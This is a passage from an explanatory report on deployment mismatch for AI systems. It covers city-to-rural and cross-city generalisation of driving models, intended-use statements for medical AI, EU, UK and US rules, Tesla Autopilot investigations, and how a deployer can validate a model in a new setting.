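The simplest policies did badly in unfamiliar conditions. A fully connected network averaged 36.9% success and a convolutional network 40.4%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, reached 57.2%. Three other policies used the same type of network on top of features from a foundation model, which the team left unchanged. The table shows their success rates, the time each policy takes to make a decision, and how far a car travels in that time at 80 km/h. Some times are approximate because the paper gives them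 as multiples of another policy's time.

| Policy | Mean success in unfamiliar conditions | Time per decision | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision transformer alone | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.4 m |
| With DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.9 m |
| With CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 1.5 m |
| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 52 m |

The best policy would be too slow to use on a fast rural road, because the car would travel 52 metres between decisions. CLIP responds 35 times as fast, but its success rate is about two points lower. The transformer's success rate fell to 49.2% when it was given the last 16 frames instead of one.

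Changing a single factor reduced success by very different amounts, depending on the factor. The figures below are averages over the policies tested, relative to each policy's success in its training conditions.

| Single change | Average drop |
|---|---:|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
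| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

The direction of the shift matters: the drop was more than twice as large from night to day as from day to night. The 31% drop from rural to urban is therefore a poor estimate of the drop from urban to rural. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the difficulty of urban scenes to clutter, dense detail and objects that hide one another. A model trained in cities would encounter less of this on rural roads, so its performance might drop less, but it could drop more if the model relies on kerbs and painted lines.

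The effects of combined changes didn't simply add up. Moving to an urban scene at night reduced success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. Changing both from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81.0%. With BLIP-2 features, average success was 89.0% after one change, 87.6% after two and 89.8% after three. Each average covers a different set of conditions, and the one-change set includes this policy's worst condition, so the similar averages don't show that extra changes do no harm.

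That condition, an ordinary dry summer day in a city, had a success rate of only 60.6%. Success was higher in the city at night (84.8%) and in rain (80.7%). Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see, but that doesn't explain the result in rain. The recorded city drives may also differ in ways that the five factors leave out, such as how sharply the streets bend. Success averaged 96.3% across the paper's nine unfamiliar rural conditions and 76.8% across its six unfamiliar urban ones. A developer who quoted only the overall average of 88.5% would hide the low success rate in the condition that a city operator would meet most often.

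Some of the paper's advice about training data rests on uneven comparisons. It reports a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recorded drives instead of 5, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets are from summer, the gain is 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The paper also recommends training on snowy winter days because the policy trained on them averaged 98% when one condition changed. But only one test condition in its main table is a single change away from a snowy winter day with cars. It replaces the cars with animals, which is a fairly mild change everywhere else.

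Only one of Mallak and Maalouf's training sets included city data. It combined rural summer days, rural summer nights and urban summer days. With BLIP-2 features, the policy trained on this set succeeded on 93.1% of city runs in rain, compared with 80.7% for the policy trained on rural days alone. On city runs with animals, success rose from 63.6% to 87.5%. Rural success fell slightly, from 100% to 98.9% on summer days and from 99.1% to 94.1% on snowy winter days. These results support training on both kinds of road, but they don't show how a policy trained only in cities would perform on rural roads.

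### Moving from one city to another

Tests between cities use real recordings and show how much a change of place can matter even when both places are urban. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained an end-to-end planner in Boston or Singapore and tested it in both. For each scene they measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. They also counted how often the planned path would cause a collision.

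The table compares two versions of the planner. In the supervised version, the image network first learned from labelled everyday photographs. In the self-supervised version, it first learned from unlabelled driving images by predicting hidden parts of each image from the rest.

| Trained in → tested in | Supervised: path error | Supervised: collisions | Self-supervised: path error | Self-supervised: collisions |
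|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston → Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% | 0.79 m | 0.65% |
| Boston → Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% | 0.95 m | 0.49% |
| Singapore → Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% | 2.50 m | 3.74% |
| Singapore → Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% | 3.50 m | 6.53% |

The supervised planner's accuracy in Boston did not predict its performance in Singapore, where its path error was almost ten times as high and its collision rate about nineteen times as high. Its average error in Singapore was 5.86 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane.

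Naeinian and colleagues point out that Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left. This is a form of concept shift, because the correct path through a similar scene changes. But the side of the road can't be the whole explanation, since it also changes between Singapore and Boston, and that move raised the supervised planner's error only from 0.87 to 1.11 metres. The pattern also depends on the network. A version with a large network pretrained on everyday photographs, then adjusted during driving training, did worse going from Singapore to Boston (5.60 metres) than from Boston to Singapore (3.61 metres).

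The self-supervised version looks like a remedy only in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows show that when trained in Singapore, it drove poorly even there. A variant given square images did well in both cities when trained in Singapore, but its error was 3.93 metres when it was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. None of the methods did well in every direction, and each figure comes from a single training run. The unlabelled driving images also came from nuScenes, which was recorded in both cities. If the team used images from both, the network had already seen the streets of the "new" city, and the test was easier than a move to an unknown place.

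A model can also score well in a city partly because it has memorized the streets. In NAVSIM, a standard test that replays recorded scenes from four cities, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained each planner twice, once on the original training set and once on a set from separate areas, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The original training set often included other drives through the same places.

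NAVSIM rates each planned path with a score that Naeinian and colleagues give as

score = NC × DAC × [5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C] / 12

NC measures how well the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC whether the car keeps a safe time from a collision, and C comfort. Because the formula multiplies by DAC, a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero whatever its other marks.

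On a scale of 0 to 100, the three planners that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they hadn't seen the area in training. A simple planner with no sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most, and the share of its plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its loss was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

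The planners' maps also suggest that they memorised places. On ground hidden from the sensors, DiffusionDrive's predicted road had an IoU of 0.65 when it was trained on the original set and 0.48 when it was trained on separate areas. Training without any map task didn't close the gap in driving scores, so the planner apparently memorised places even when it wasn't trained to map them.

Leaving a whole city out of training had a larger effect. Two planners trained without Pittsburgh lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the streets may not account for the whole loss. An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues found no drop when it left out Pittsburgh, but it tested a different planner, partly on artificially redrawn scenes. Poh and colleagues don't claim that their result would hold on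 such scenes.

For a city operator that wants to drive in the countryside, the published score may therefore already be too high. Some of the score depends on familiar streets, and the planner would lose that advantage on any new road, rural or urban.

### What adaptation recovers

A developer can adapt a model with data from the new setting instead of using it unchanged. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, designed a method for moving end-to-end planners between cities. It stores a set of numerical descriptions of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human driver took. For a new scene, it first chooses a group of similar situations, such as left turns, then estimates a path from how closely the scene resembles each member of the group:

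path = w + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ W

uncertainty = κ(e, e) − κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ κ(B, e) + noise

Here e describes the new scene, B the stored situations, w the average path in the group, and W the difference between each stored path and that average, while κ measures similarity. During adaptation, the planner treats the estimated paths as provisional correct answers, so the developer needs fewer human-driven examples. The developer can also label the most uncertain scenes first.

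If a rural scene resembles none of the stored situations, κ(e, B) is close to zero. The formulas then give a path close to the group's average, whatever the road ahead looks like, and an uncertainty close to its maximum. The method would be good at identifying such scenes but poor at supplying the right path for them, so someone would still have to collect rural drives. Yasarla and colleagues at Qualcomm report that their method adapts planners better than ordinary further training does, in tests that include moves between cities and degraded images.

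In *When the City Teaches the Car*, Xu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists from LiDAR data in Town07, a rural town in the CARLA simulator, and tested it in the urban Town10. They measured average precision, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity and has a maximum of 100.

| Training | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
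| Rural town only | 59.2 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Urban town only | 82.3 | 79.3 | 68.5 |
| Rural town, then adapted to the urban one | 81.9 | 79.9 | 76.1 |

Adaptation recovered nearly all of the lost performance on cars and did better than urban training on cyclists. Part of the original drop comes from the test's design, because Xu and colleagues deliberately put larger vehicles in the rural town and smaller ones in the urban town. A detector that draws its boxes too large loses points even when it finds the car.

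Their adaptation method would also be hard to use in the other direction. It relies on 12 sensor stations beside the town's roads, which learn to recognise moving objects and send their detections to passing cars as training labels. Cities have begun to install such equipment, but a county with hundreds of kilometres of quiet roads is unlikely to, and its sparse traffic would give the stations less to learn from. The team also found that simulated communication errors lowered the pedestrian score of a detector trained from scratch in the urban town from 79.3 to 52.3.

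### Real vehicles on rural roads

There is even less evidence from real vehicles. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) put a model trained in simulation into a full-size car. The car followed its lane on a rural road in a public park, in spring daylight, and avoided cones and boxes in a dim underground garage without clear lanes. This is encouraging because simulated results sometimes don't carry over to a real car at all. But the experiment tested a move from simulation to reality, not from city streets to the countryside. A successful demonstration also can't show how often the model would fail in rain, at higher speed or on loose gravel.

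In rural pilots, the University of Iowa has run an automated van on roads around Iowa City, and a service called goMARTI has offered rides in automated vehicles in Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Both had a trained operator on board who could take over, so a completed trip doesn't show that the software could have managed alone. Serious crashes are also too rare to estimate their rate from a few vehicles. Records of where and why the operators took over would be more useful for planning a rural service, especially if they separated gravel from asphalt and open road from tree cover. Commercial driverless taxis have covered far more distance, but mostly in and around large cities, so their safety records don't show how safe they would be on rural roads.

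## What counts as a deployment mismatch, technically and in law?

A deployment mismatch is a gap between the conditions a developer designed or tested a system for and the conditions in which people use it. A hospital or vehicle operator can check for this gap in at least four ways, which can give different answers about the same system. The law relies mainly on one of them, comparing the system's actual use with the developer's statement of its intended use, which is often incomplete.

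### Four tests

The simplest check is to read the developer's documents. Under this use test, a deployment is mismatched if its purpose, users, inputs or conditions fall outside the intended use or, for a vehicle, the ODD. Under the input test, it is mismatched if the new inputs differ from the source data by more than a set amount, and under the error test, if the error rate in the new setting exceeds an agreed limit. Under the evidence test, it is mismatched if no adequate study of the system covers the new conditions, even if the system might perform well there.

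Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) drew some of these distinctions in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*. They defined misapplication as the use of a system in a way its creators did not intend, and pointed out that it can cause harm even if the system is ideal. Their example is a driver who takes both hands off the wheel of a partly autonomous car. They listed differences between training and deployment data as a separate risk, for example when a vehicle trained in Sweden encounters kangaroos in Australia.

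The table applies the four tests to changes of setting described in earlier sections. For the error test, it assumes the deployer would accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity or, for a vehicle, in the share of trips completed.

| Change of setting | Outside the stated use? | Do the inputs differ? | Error above the limit? | Is evidence missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate detector used on breast biopsies | Yes, for Galen and Paige Prostate | Yes | Unknown | Yes, for commercial detectors on biopsies |
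| Prostate biopsy detector used on surgical specimens | Yes, for both products | Yes | Yes, in one small study (43 points) | Partly |
| Mammography detector used on another manufacturer's machines | Depends on whether the statement names machines | Yes | Possibly, according to simulations | Depends on the machines in the developer's tests |
| City driving model used on rural roads | Depends on the ODD | Yes | Yes, in one simulation (21 points) | Mostly |

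The input test gives the same answer in every row, so it doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The result can also depend on how many images the deployer compares. Suppose a new machine produces images that are slightly brighter on average. The usual statistic for comparing two averages is

z = δ √(n / 2)

Here δ is the difference in standard deviations and n is the number of images from each machine. A z above about 2 counts as statistically significant. If δ is 0.02, z is about 0.45 with 1,000 images from each machine and about 4.5 with 100,000, so the same difference is significant only in the larger sample. A deployer therefore needs to decide how large a difference matters, as well as test whether one exists.

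Even a large difference doesn't prove that the model will do worse. The skin-disease classifier, for example, was more accurate on its second atlas. The input test also can't detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same.

The use test is quick to apply, but a system can stay within its intended use and still perform badly. Lunit's mammography detector, for example, missed a larger share of cancers at Emory than in the study behind its FDA clearance. A departure from the intended use can also be harmless. Galen's statement names one model of scanner, and another model might produce nearly identical images.

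The error test comes closest to measuring what matters to patients and road users, but its result depends on how error is measured. In the earlier worked example, a scanner that lowered every score reduced the overall error even though the detector missed more cancers. That change would have passed a limit on overall error but failed a limit on missed cancers. The test also requires correct answers for cases from the new setting, so it can't detect a mismatch in a use that nobody has tried.

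A deployer can apply the evidence test before first using the system. Finding a study isn't enough, because the deployer also has to check that the results were good and judge whether the study's conditions are close enough to its own. For example, the study of surgical prostate specimens covers that change of setting, but its results were poor. The evidence test still seems the safest starting point because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system in new conditions.

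### The domain as part of a performance claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) makes the related argument that the domain, meaning the users, environments and conditions in which performance was measured, is part of a performance claim and not a qualification to add afterwards.

By this argument, the complete claim behind "93.9% sensitivity" is that pathologists using Galen reached that figure on prostate slides of the kind in that study. A poor result on breast tissue wouldn't contradict it.

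Lin, Guo and colleagues use automated driving as their main example. Test operators in California have had to report disengagements, in which a vehicle leaves autonomous mode, but companies choose different routes and conditions for their tests. Federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and several reports may describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars compared crash rates with human benchmarks, but its conclusions depend on how well those benchmarks match the roads and conditions in which the cars drove.

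A calculation with invented figures shows how misleading a comparison can be without the domain. Suppose company A's cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million on rural roads. Company B's cars are worse on both, with rates of 1.2 and 5. If A drives half its miles on rural roads and B drives only a tenth of its miles there, their overall rates are

A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

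B: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.58

Company B looks safer on overall crash rates, although its cars crash more often on each type of road. An operator planning a rural service would choose the wrong supplier if it relied on those rates.

The paper presents an argument but no new measurements, and it does not specify how precisely to describe a domain. A description as broad as "mammograms" omits the machine's manufacturer, which can make a large difference, but if the description included every detail of a laboratory's equipment and routine, no existing study would apply to any other laboratory. A reasonable compromise is to include the conditions that experiments have shown to affect the system or similar systems.

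### What intended-use statements leave out

The use test works only if the developer's statement is clear and complete. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) examined such statements for radiology AI products on the European market. In 2022, they asked companies for the statements for 203 products and received 157, which left 139 after they removed duplicates and discontinued products.

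The researchers checked each statement for six items drawn from international standards. Three of them scored the same 30 statements, agreed on how to apply the definitions, then divided up the rest.

| Item | Statements that included it |
|---|---:|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) |
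| Environment of use | 24 (17%) |

Of the 139 statements, 132 (95%) lacked at least one of the six items, and more than half lacked at least three. One statement described software for prioritising X-rays and highlighting abnormalities but did not specify the body part, the condition, the patients or the user.

The two least common items, the environment and the patient population, are closely connected with distribution shift. The environment includes the clinical setting, such as screening or emergency care, and any hardware requirements. A hospital replacing its mammography machines would often be unable to tell from the statement whether the new ones are suitable. If the statement omits the patient population, the hospital also can't tell whether the developer meant the system to be used for children or for people who have had cancer before.

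Some statements were also ambiguous because a disclaimer conflicted with the product's claimed function. Of the 139 statements, 56 contained a disclaimer, and 13 of those (9% of all products) had this conflict. For example, one chest X-ray tool listed suspected findings and marked their locations, but its statement ruled out use as a diagnostic device.

The newer EU Medical Device Regulation seems to have helped a little. By the study's counts, 31% of the statements for products certified under it mentioned the patient population, compared with 18% under the older rules. The share mentioning the environment was almost the same under both, at 19% and 17%. These comparisons are rough because only 32 products had certificates under the newer regulation.

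The companies supplied the statements for a public website, and their full regulatory files may have contained more. The results also date from 2022. But a hospital choosing a product may have little information beyond the public statement, and van Leeuwen and colleagues note that companies rarely made even that available.

### The FDA's warning about stroke software

Software can be applied outside its intended use even when it receives exactly the images it was built for. Some imaging software looks for a blockage in one of the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. In April 2022, the FDA letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* warned US health care providers that some of them might not know what this software was for.

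The software flags suspicious brain scans so an imaging physician can read them sooner. It doesn't diagnose a blockage or rule one out, and unflagged scans stay in the queue for a physician to read. If doctors treat an unflagged scan as clear, they may miss a stroke. A doctor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to help patients under time pressure.

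Suppose the software flags 90 of every 100 scans that show a blockage, and a physician misses 5% of the blockages in the scans they read. If the software only changes the reading order, the physician reads all 100 scans and misses about 5 blockages. If nobody reads the unflagged scans, the hospital misses the 10 blockages in those scans, plus 4 or 5 of the 90 that the software flagged. Missed blockages almost triple, although the software's sensitivity is still 90%.

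Neither the input test nor an error test that measured only the software would detect a problem here. The use test does, because the intended use covers prioritising scans but not diagnosing patients from them.

The FDA also told providers to check which arteries a product was designed and tested for. A brain scan can show arteries that the software does not cover, so a physician may wrongly assume the software has checked them all. In July 2023, the FDA added a study of how such products perform in practice but left its recommendations unchanged. The letter is evidence that the FDA took the risk seriously, but it does not show how common the misuse was because it includes no count of patients harmed or hospitals that misused the software.

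### Off-label use in the United States

The FDA's letter was a reminder and did not impose a ban. *FDA advises on intended use of software* (McCarty, 2022) notes that clinicians in the United States may still use medical products outside their labelled indications, which is called off-label use. Federal law protects a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient.

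The FDA clears a device for particular indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients it is meant for. A developer that wants to market the device for a substantially different use generally needs a new clearance or approval. A US pathologist could probably try a prostate detector on a breast biopsy, but its developer couldn't advertise it for that purpose under the prostate clearance.

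It is less clear how far this protection extends to a laboratory that routinely runs the detector on every breast slide, because the law is about a practitioner treating a patient. A clinician who is allowed to use a device off-label can still face a malpractice claim if the decision to use it was careless.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties in the EU

EU law gives more weight to the developer's intended purpose. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, the Medical Device Regulation defines this purpose by the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines it similarly but also includes the specific context and conditions of use. A sales brochure can therefore help define the intended purpose, which is a problem if it advertises uses that the instructions don't allow.

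The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to use it according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's own duties in certain cases, including these two:

- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

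Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, made after it reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

If a hospital retrained a prostate detector on breast slides, it would change both the system and its purpose, and would probably become the provider under the AI Act. Its legal position would be less certain if it only ran breast slides through the unmodified software. The Act's definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the rule about changing the purpose alone applies to systems that were not already high-risk, which normally excludes cancer detectors.

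Article 16 of the EU's medical-device regulations covers this situation more directly. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that adopted a prostate detector as its routine breast test could fall under this rule even without altering the software. A doctor's off-label decision for one patient is largely a matter for national law.

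The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital has to rely mainly on medical-device law.

### The UK's AI Airlock case studies

In the UK, a device's intended purpose also determines its risk class and the evidence it needs. The medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers explore difficult regulatory questions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (July 2026) contains several cases about the limits of an intended purpose. The developers wrote the case studies, and the findings are not MHRA policy.

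The case closest to the prostate detector is Octopath, a University College London system that finds and counts features such as dividing cells in tissue slides. The team reported an F1 score of about 0.84 across several tissue types, including breast, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma. They proposed reusing evidence about features shared across tissues, then testing clinical performance separately for each disease.

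Representatives of the UK's Approved Bodies, which certify medical devices, said current practice typically requires clinical revalidation for each new tissue type. They were concerned that the tissue surrounding the cells differs. The benign breast lesions that can resemble prostate cancer support that caution, since a detector could recognise individual cells correctly and still misjudge the whole slide. But the requirement is hard to meet for rare diseases. The Octopath team noted that only about 50 cases a year may be available for some rare sarcomas (cancers of bone or soft tissue).

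Another product in the report, PANProfiler Colorectal, looks for genetic features of bowel cancer, and its intended purpose covers both biopsies and surgical specimens. Participants in the report's workshop warned that many small updates can together change a product's purpose.

An AI system's output can go beyond the system's intended purpose without any decision by the deployer. TORTUS records consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its developer has certified it in the lowest risk class, and its intended purpose excludes replacing a clinician's decisions. The developer looked for passages in the notes that the consultation did not support and that could influence a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. Without TORTUS's safety systems, 39% of notes from real consultations and 56% of notes from simulated ones contained such passages.

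A system that checks each note against the consultation reduced the share of affected passages from 2.9% to 1.3% in real notes and from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated ones. The remaining 1.3% could still affect many notes, because each note contains many passages. If the 2.9% were spread evenly, notes would need about 17 passages each for 39% of them to be affected. At 1.3%, about one note in five would still contain an unsupported passage of this kind. The developer tested its own product, so an independent check would be useful.

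The legal significance of these errors is unresolved. The developer argues that a product's class depends on its intended purpose, so unintended errors shouldn't change the class. The report similarly distinguishes errors, which the manufacturer should control, from deliberate features that help doctors make decisions, which may extend the purpose. But a doctor may act on an invented diagnosis in a note whether or not the developer intended it, which is a reason to monitor what the software does as well as its intended purpose.

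Numan, a digital healthcare company, examined a similar boundary for Nu, its health coach for people in a weight-loss programme. It showed workshop participants four versions of Nu, ranging from general lifestyle advice to personal advice based on blood tests and past conversations. Participants became most concerned when Nu interpreted a person's own blood results. They discussed, for example, whether telling someone they had "low iron" differed from telling them they had "iron deficiency", but did not agree on an exact boundary.

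They did broadly agree that a disclaimer wouldn't settle the question if the product encouraged people to use it for medical advice. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the same view among participants from industry, medicine and regulation, who thought a product's actual functions and risks should count for more than its disclaimers.

The intended-purpose guidance may change. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists an update to it among the programme's main recommendations. The agency announced a third phase on 6 October 2026, according to its *AI Airlock* web page.

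### Arguments for and against off-label use

Off-label use lets doctors treat patients the developer did not have in mind. A company may have little commercial reason to seek approval for a rare disease, and if there are only 50 cases a year, it may be unable to collect enough evidence. Waiting for a product with the right label could leave those patients with nothing. Intended-use statements are also often incomplete, so a sensible use may fall outside one, or it may be impossible to tell whether it does.

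However, software differs from an off-label drug in ways that weaken this argument. A doctor who tries a drug on one patient can often watch for a response and stop. A detector may process every slide in a laboratory, and a missed cancer produces no immediate sign of the error. Participants in the MHRA workshop also noted that even a low error rate can affect many patients when a product is widely used.

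The same participants wanted manufacturers to build in technical barriers to off-label use, but recognised that patients who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general-purpose chatbot with fewer safeguards. This risk matters more for a health coach than for pathology software, which patients don't operate.

The case for off-label use depends largely on what happens to the slides that the software doesn't flag. If a pathologist still examines every breast slide with the same care, an off-label detector can add false alarms and may catch something the pathologist missed. If the laboratory uses it to decide which slides need less attention, the laboratory is more likely to miss the cancers that the detector misses. The case is also much weaker when a detector tested on breast biopsies is available, because there is no longer an unmet need.

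### Tesla Autopilot on and off the highway

Drivers who use a system outside its ODD also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, safety advocates have long been concerned that Tesla did not design Autopilot for roads other than limited-access highways, which have no crossings and are entered only by ramps.

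The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. One part of the investigation covered 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA found that all 16 happened on controlled-access highways, so the type of road can't explain them. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before the crash. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

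These crashes still involved a mismatch between intended and actual use. Autopilot requires constant supervision, and the drivers apparently weren't watching the road closely enough, though they were on the kind of road Tesla had designed the system for. A description of the ODD that lists only roads and weather would not capture this mismatch.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US vehicles equipped with Autopilot, about two million. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, was a software update. It included measures for use outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, such as traffic lights, rather than simply confining Autopilot to highways. It also suspended the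 steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) covers the adequacy of the recall, including its controls on misuse and on use outside the environments Tesla designed the system for. Philip Koopman, who researches automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

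More recent investigations concern a different Tesla product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also requires an attentive driver. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) describes one that opened in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December 2025, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, and the investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles.

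In March 2026, NHTSA escalated another investigation, into nine crashes in fog and other poor visibility. According to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the software failed to alert drivers quickly when the cameras couldn't pick out hazards. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

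The fog crashes show a weakness in relying on an ODD alone. A manufacturer can exclude fog from the conditions in which its system may drive, but this protects people only if the car or the driver recognises the fog early enough to act. Poor visibility can make it harder for the car's cameras to detect that conditions have changed.

### Who sets and enforces a vehicle's ODD?

The manufacturer normally describes the ODD. In some places an authority must accept it before the vehicle can drive itself, while in others regulators mostly intervene afterwards. The table covers vehicles that can drive without constant human supervision. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot come under different rules, and the driver remains responsible for driving.

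| Rules | Who declares the ODD? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Manufacturer | National authorities, in countries that apply the rules |
| EU | Manufacturer | A national approval authority before the vehicle goes on sale, and national authorities afterwards |
| UK | The company seeking authorisation; the authorisation sets the permitted conditions | The government, which can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
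| US | Manufacturer | NHTSA, mostly through investigations and recalls, and states through their own permits |

The UN forum that approved the global rules in June 2026 doesn't inspect or license vehicles. In the EU, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's description and the evidence for it. This is called type approval because one decision covers every vehicle of the same type. A city operator adding rural roads would need a vehicle approved for them and local permission to run the service.

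The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties legal responsibility to the conditions in which a vehicle is authorised to drive itself. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from many driving offences while the authorised feature is in control. A person who uses a driver-assistance feature on a road where the car isn't authorised to drive itself is legally the driver. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

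Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act exempts high-risk AI in type-approved vehicles, and in other products covered by a list of existing safety laws, from nearly all the Act's requirements. The EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Because of this exemption, Article 25 would not make a city operator a provider if it took its vehicles onto rural roads, but a hospital that retrained a prostate detector could become one once the high-risk duties apply.

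The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which don't require a regulator to approve an ODD. NHTSA used SAE's definition of an ODD when it asked Tesla for information about Autopilot, so federal investigators do use the concept. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permit requirement for driverless vehicles.

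On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification, described in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla has told the agency that it plans to expand to more locations, but the audit concerns the safety standards and won't necessarily establish whether the cars can handle the roads there.

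## How can a deployer test whether a model fits the new setting?

A deployer can compare the two settings on paper, test the model on labelled cases from the new setting, run it alongside current practice without using its output, release it in stages, and then keep monitoring it. The easy and harmless checks come first, so a model that fails early has little chance to hurt anyone. Methods that need no labelled cases can detect a change, but their estimates of how much accuracy the model has lost are often wrong.

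### Comparing the settings on paper

The hospital with the breast biopsies would start by listing the conditions that could affect the detector: the organ, specimen type, staining, scanner, patients, how common cancer is, and what its pathologists count as positive. It would then compare each condition with the developer's intended use and with the data the developer tested on. A vehicle operator would do the same for road surface, markings, speed limits, bends, weather, and animals.

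If the developer's documents don't mention a condition, the deployer should ask about it rather than assume a match. Galen fails the comparison at the first item because its intended use covers only prostate biopsies. The hospital could still study the detector on stored breast slides, but that would be research into a new use.

The later steps are still necessary when a device has regulatory clearance. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

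### Testing on local labelled cases

Next, the hospital runs the detector on stored biopsies that pathologists have already diagnosed. The hospital should use consecutive cases, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out difficult ones, such as benign lesions that resemble cancer. It should also fix the software version and the cutoff beforehand. If it uses the results to choose a better cutoff, it needs to test that cutoff on a second set of cases. The AUC alone isn't enough, because it can stay the same while the detector misses more cancers at the fixed cutoff.

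Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the detector's sensitivity on its biopsies is above 95%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the probability of finding all of 59 cancers would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

A detector with a sensitivity of 95% or less has under a 5% chance of finding all 59 cancers in a test set from the new setting. If it finds all 59, the result supports a sensitivity above 95% with 95% confidence. A test set with 58 cancers falls just short, because a detector with 95% sensitivity would find them all with probability 0.051.

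If 5% of biopsies contain cancer, the hospital needs about 1,180 biopsies to collect 59 cancers. Even a detector with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass the test, by finding all 59, only 17% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of cancers needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

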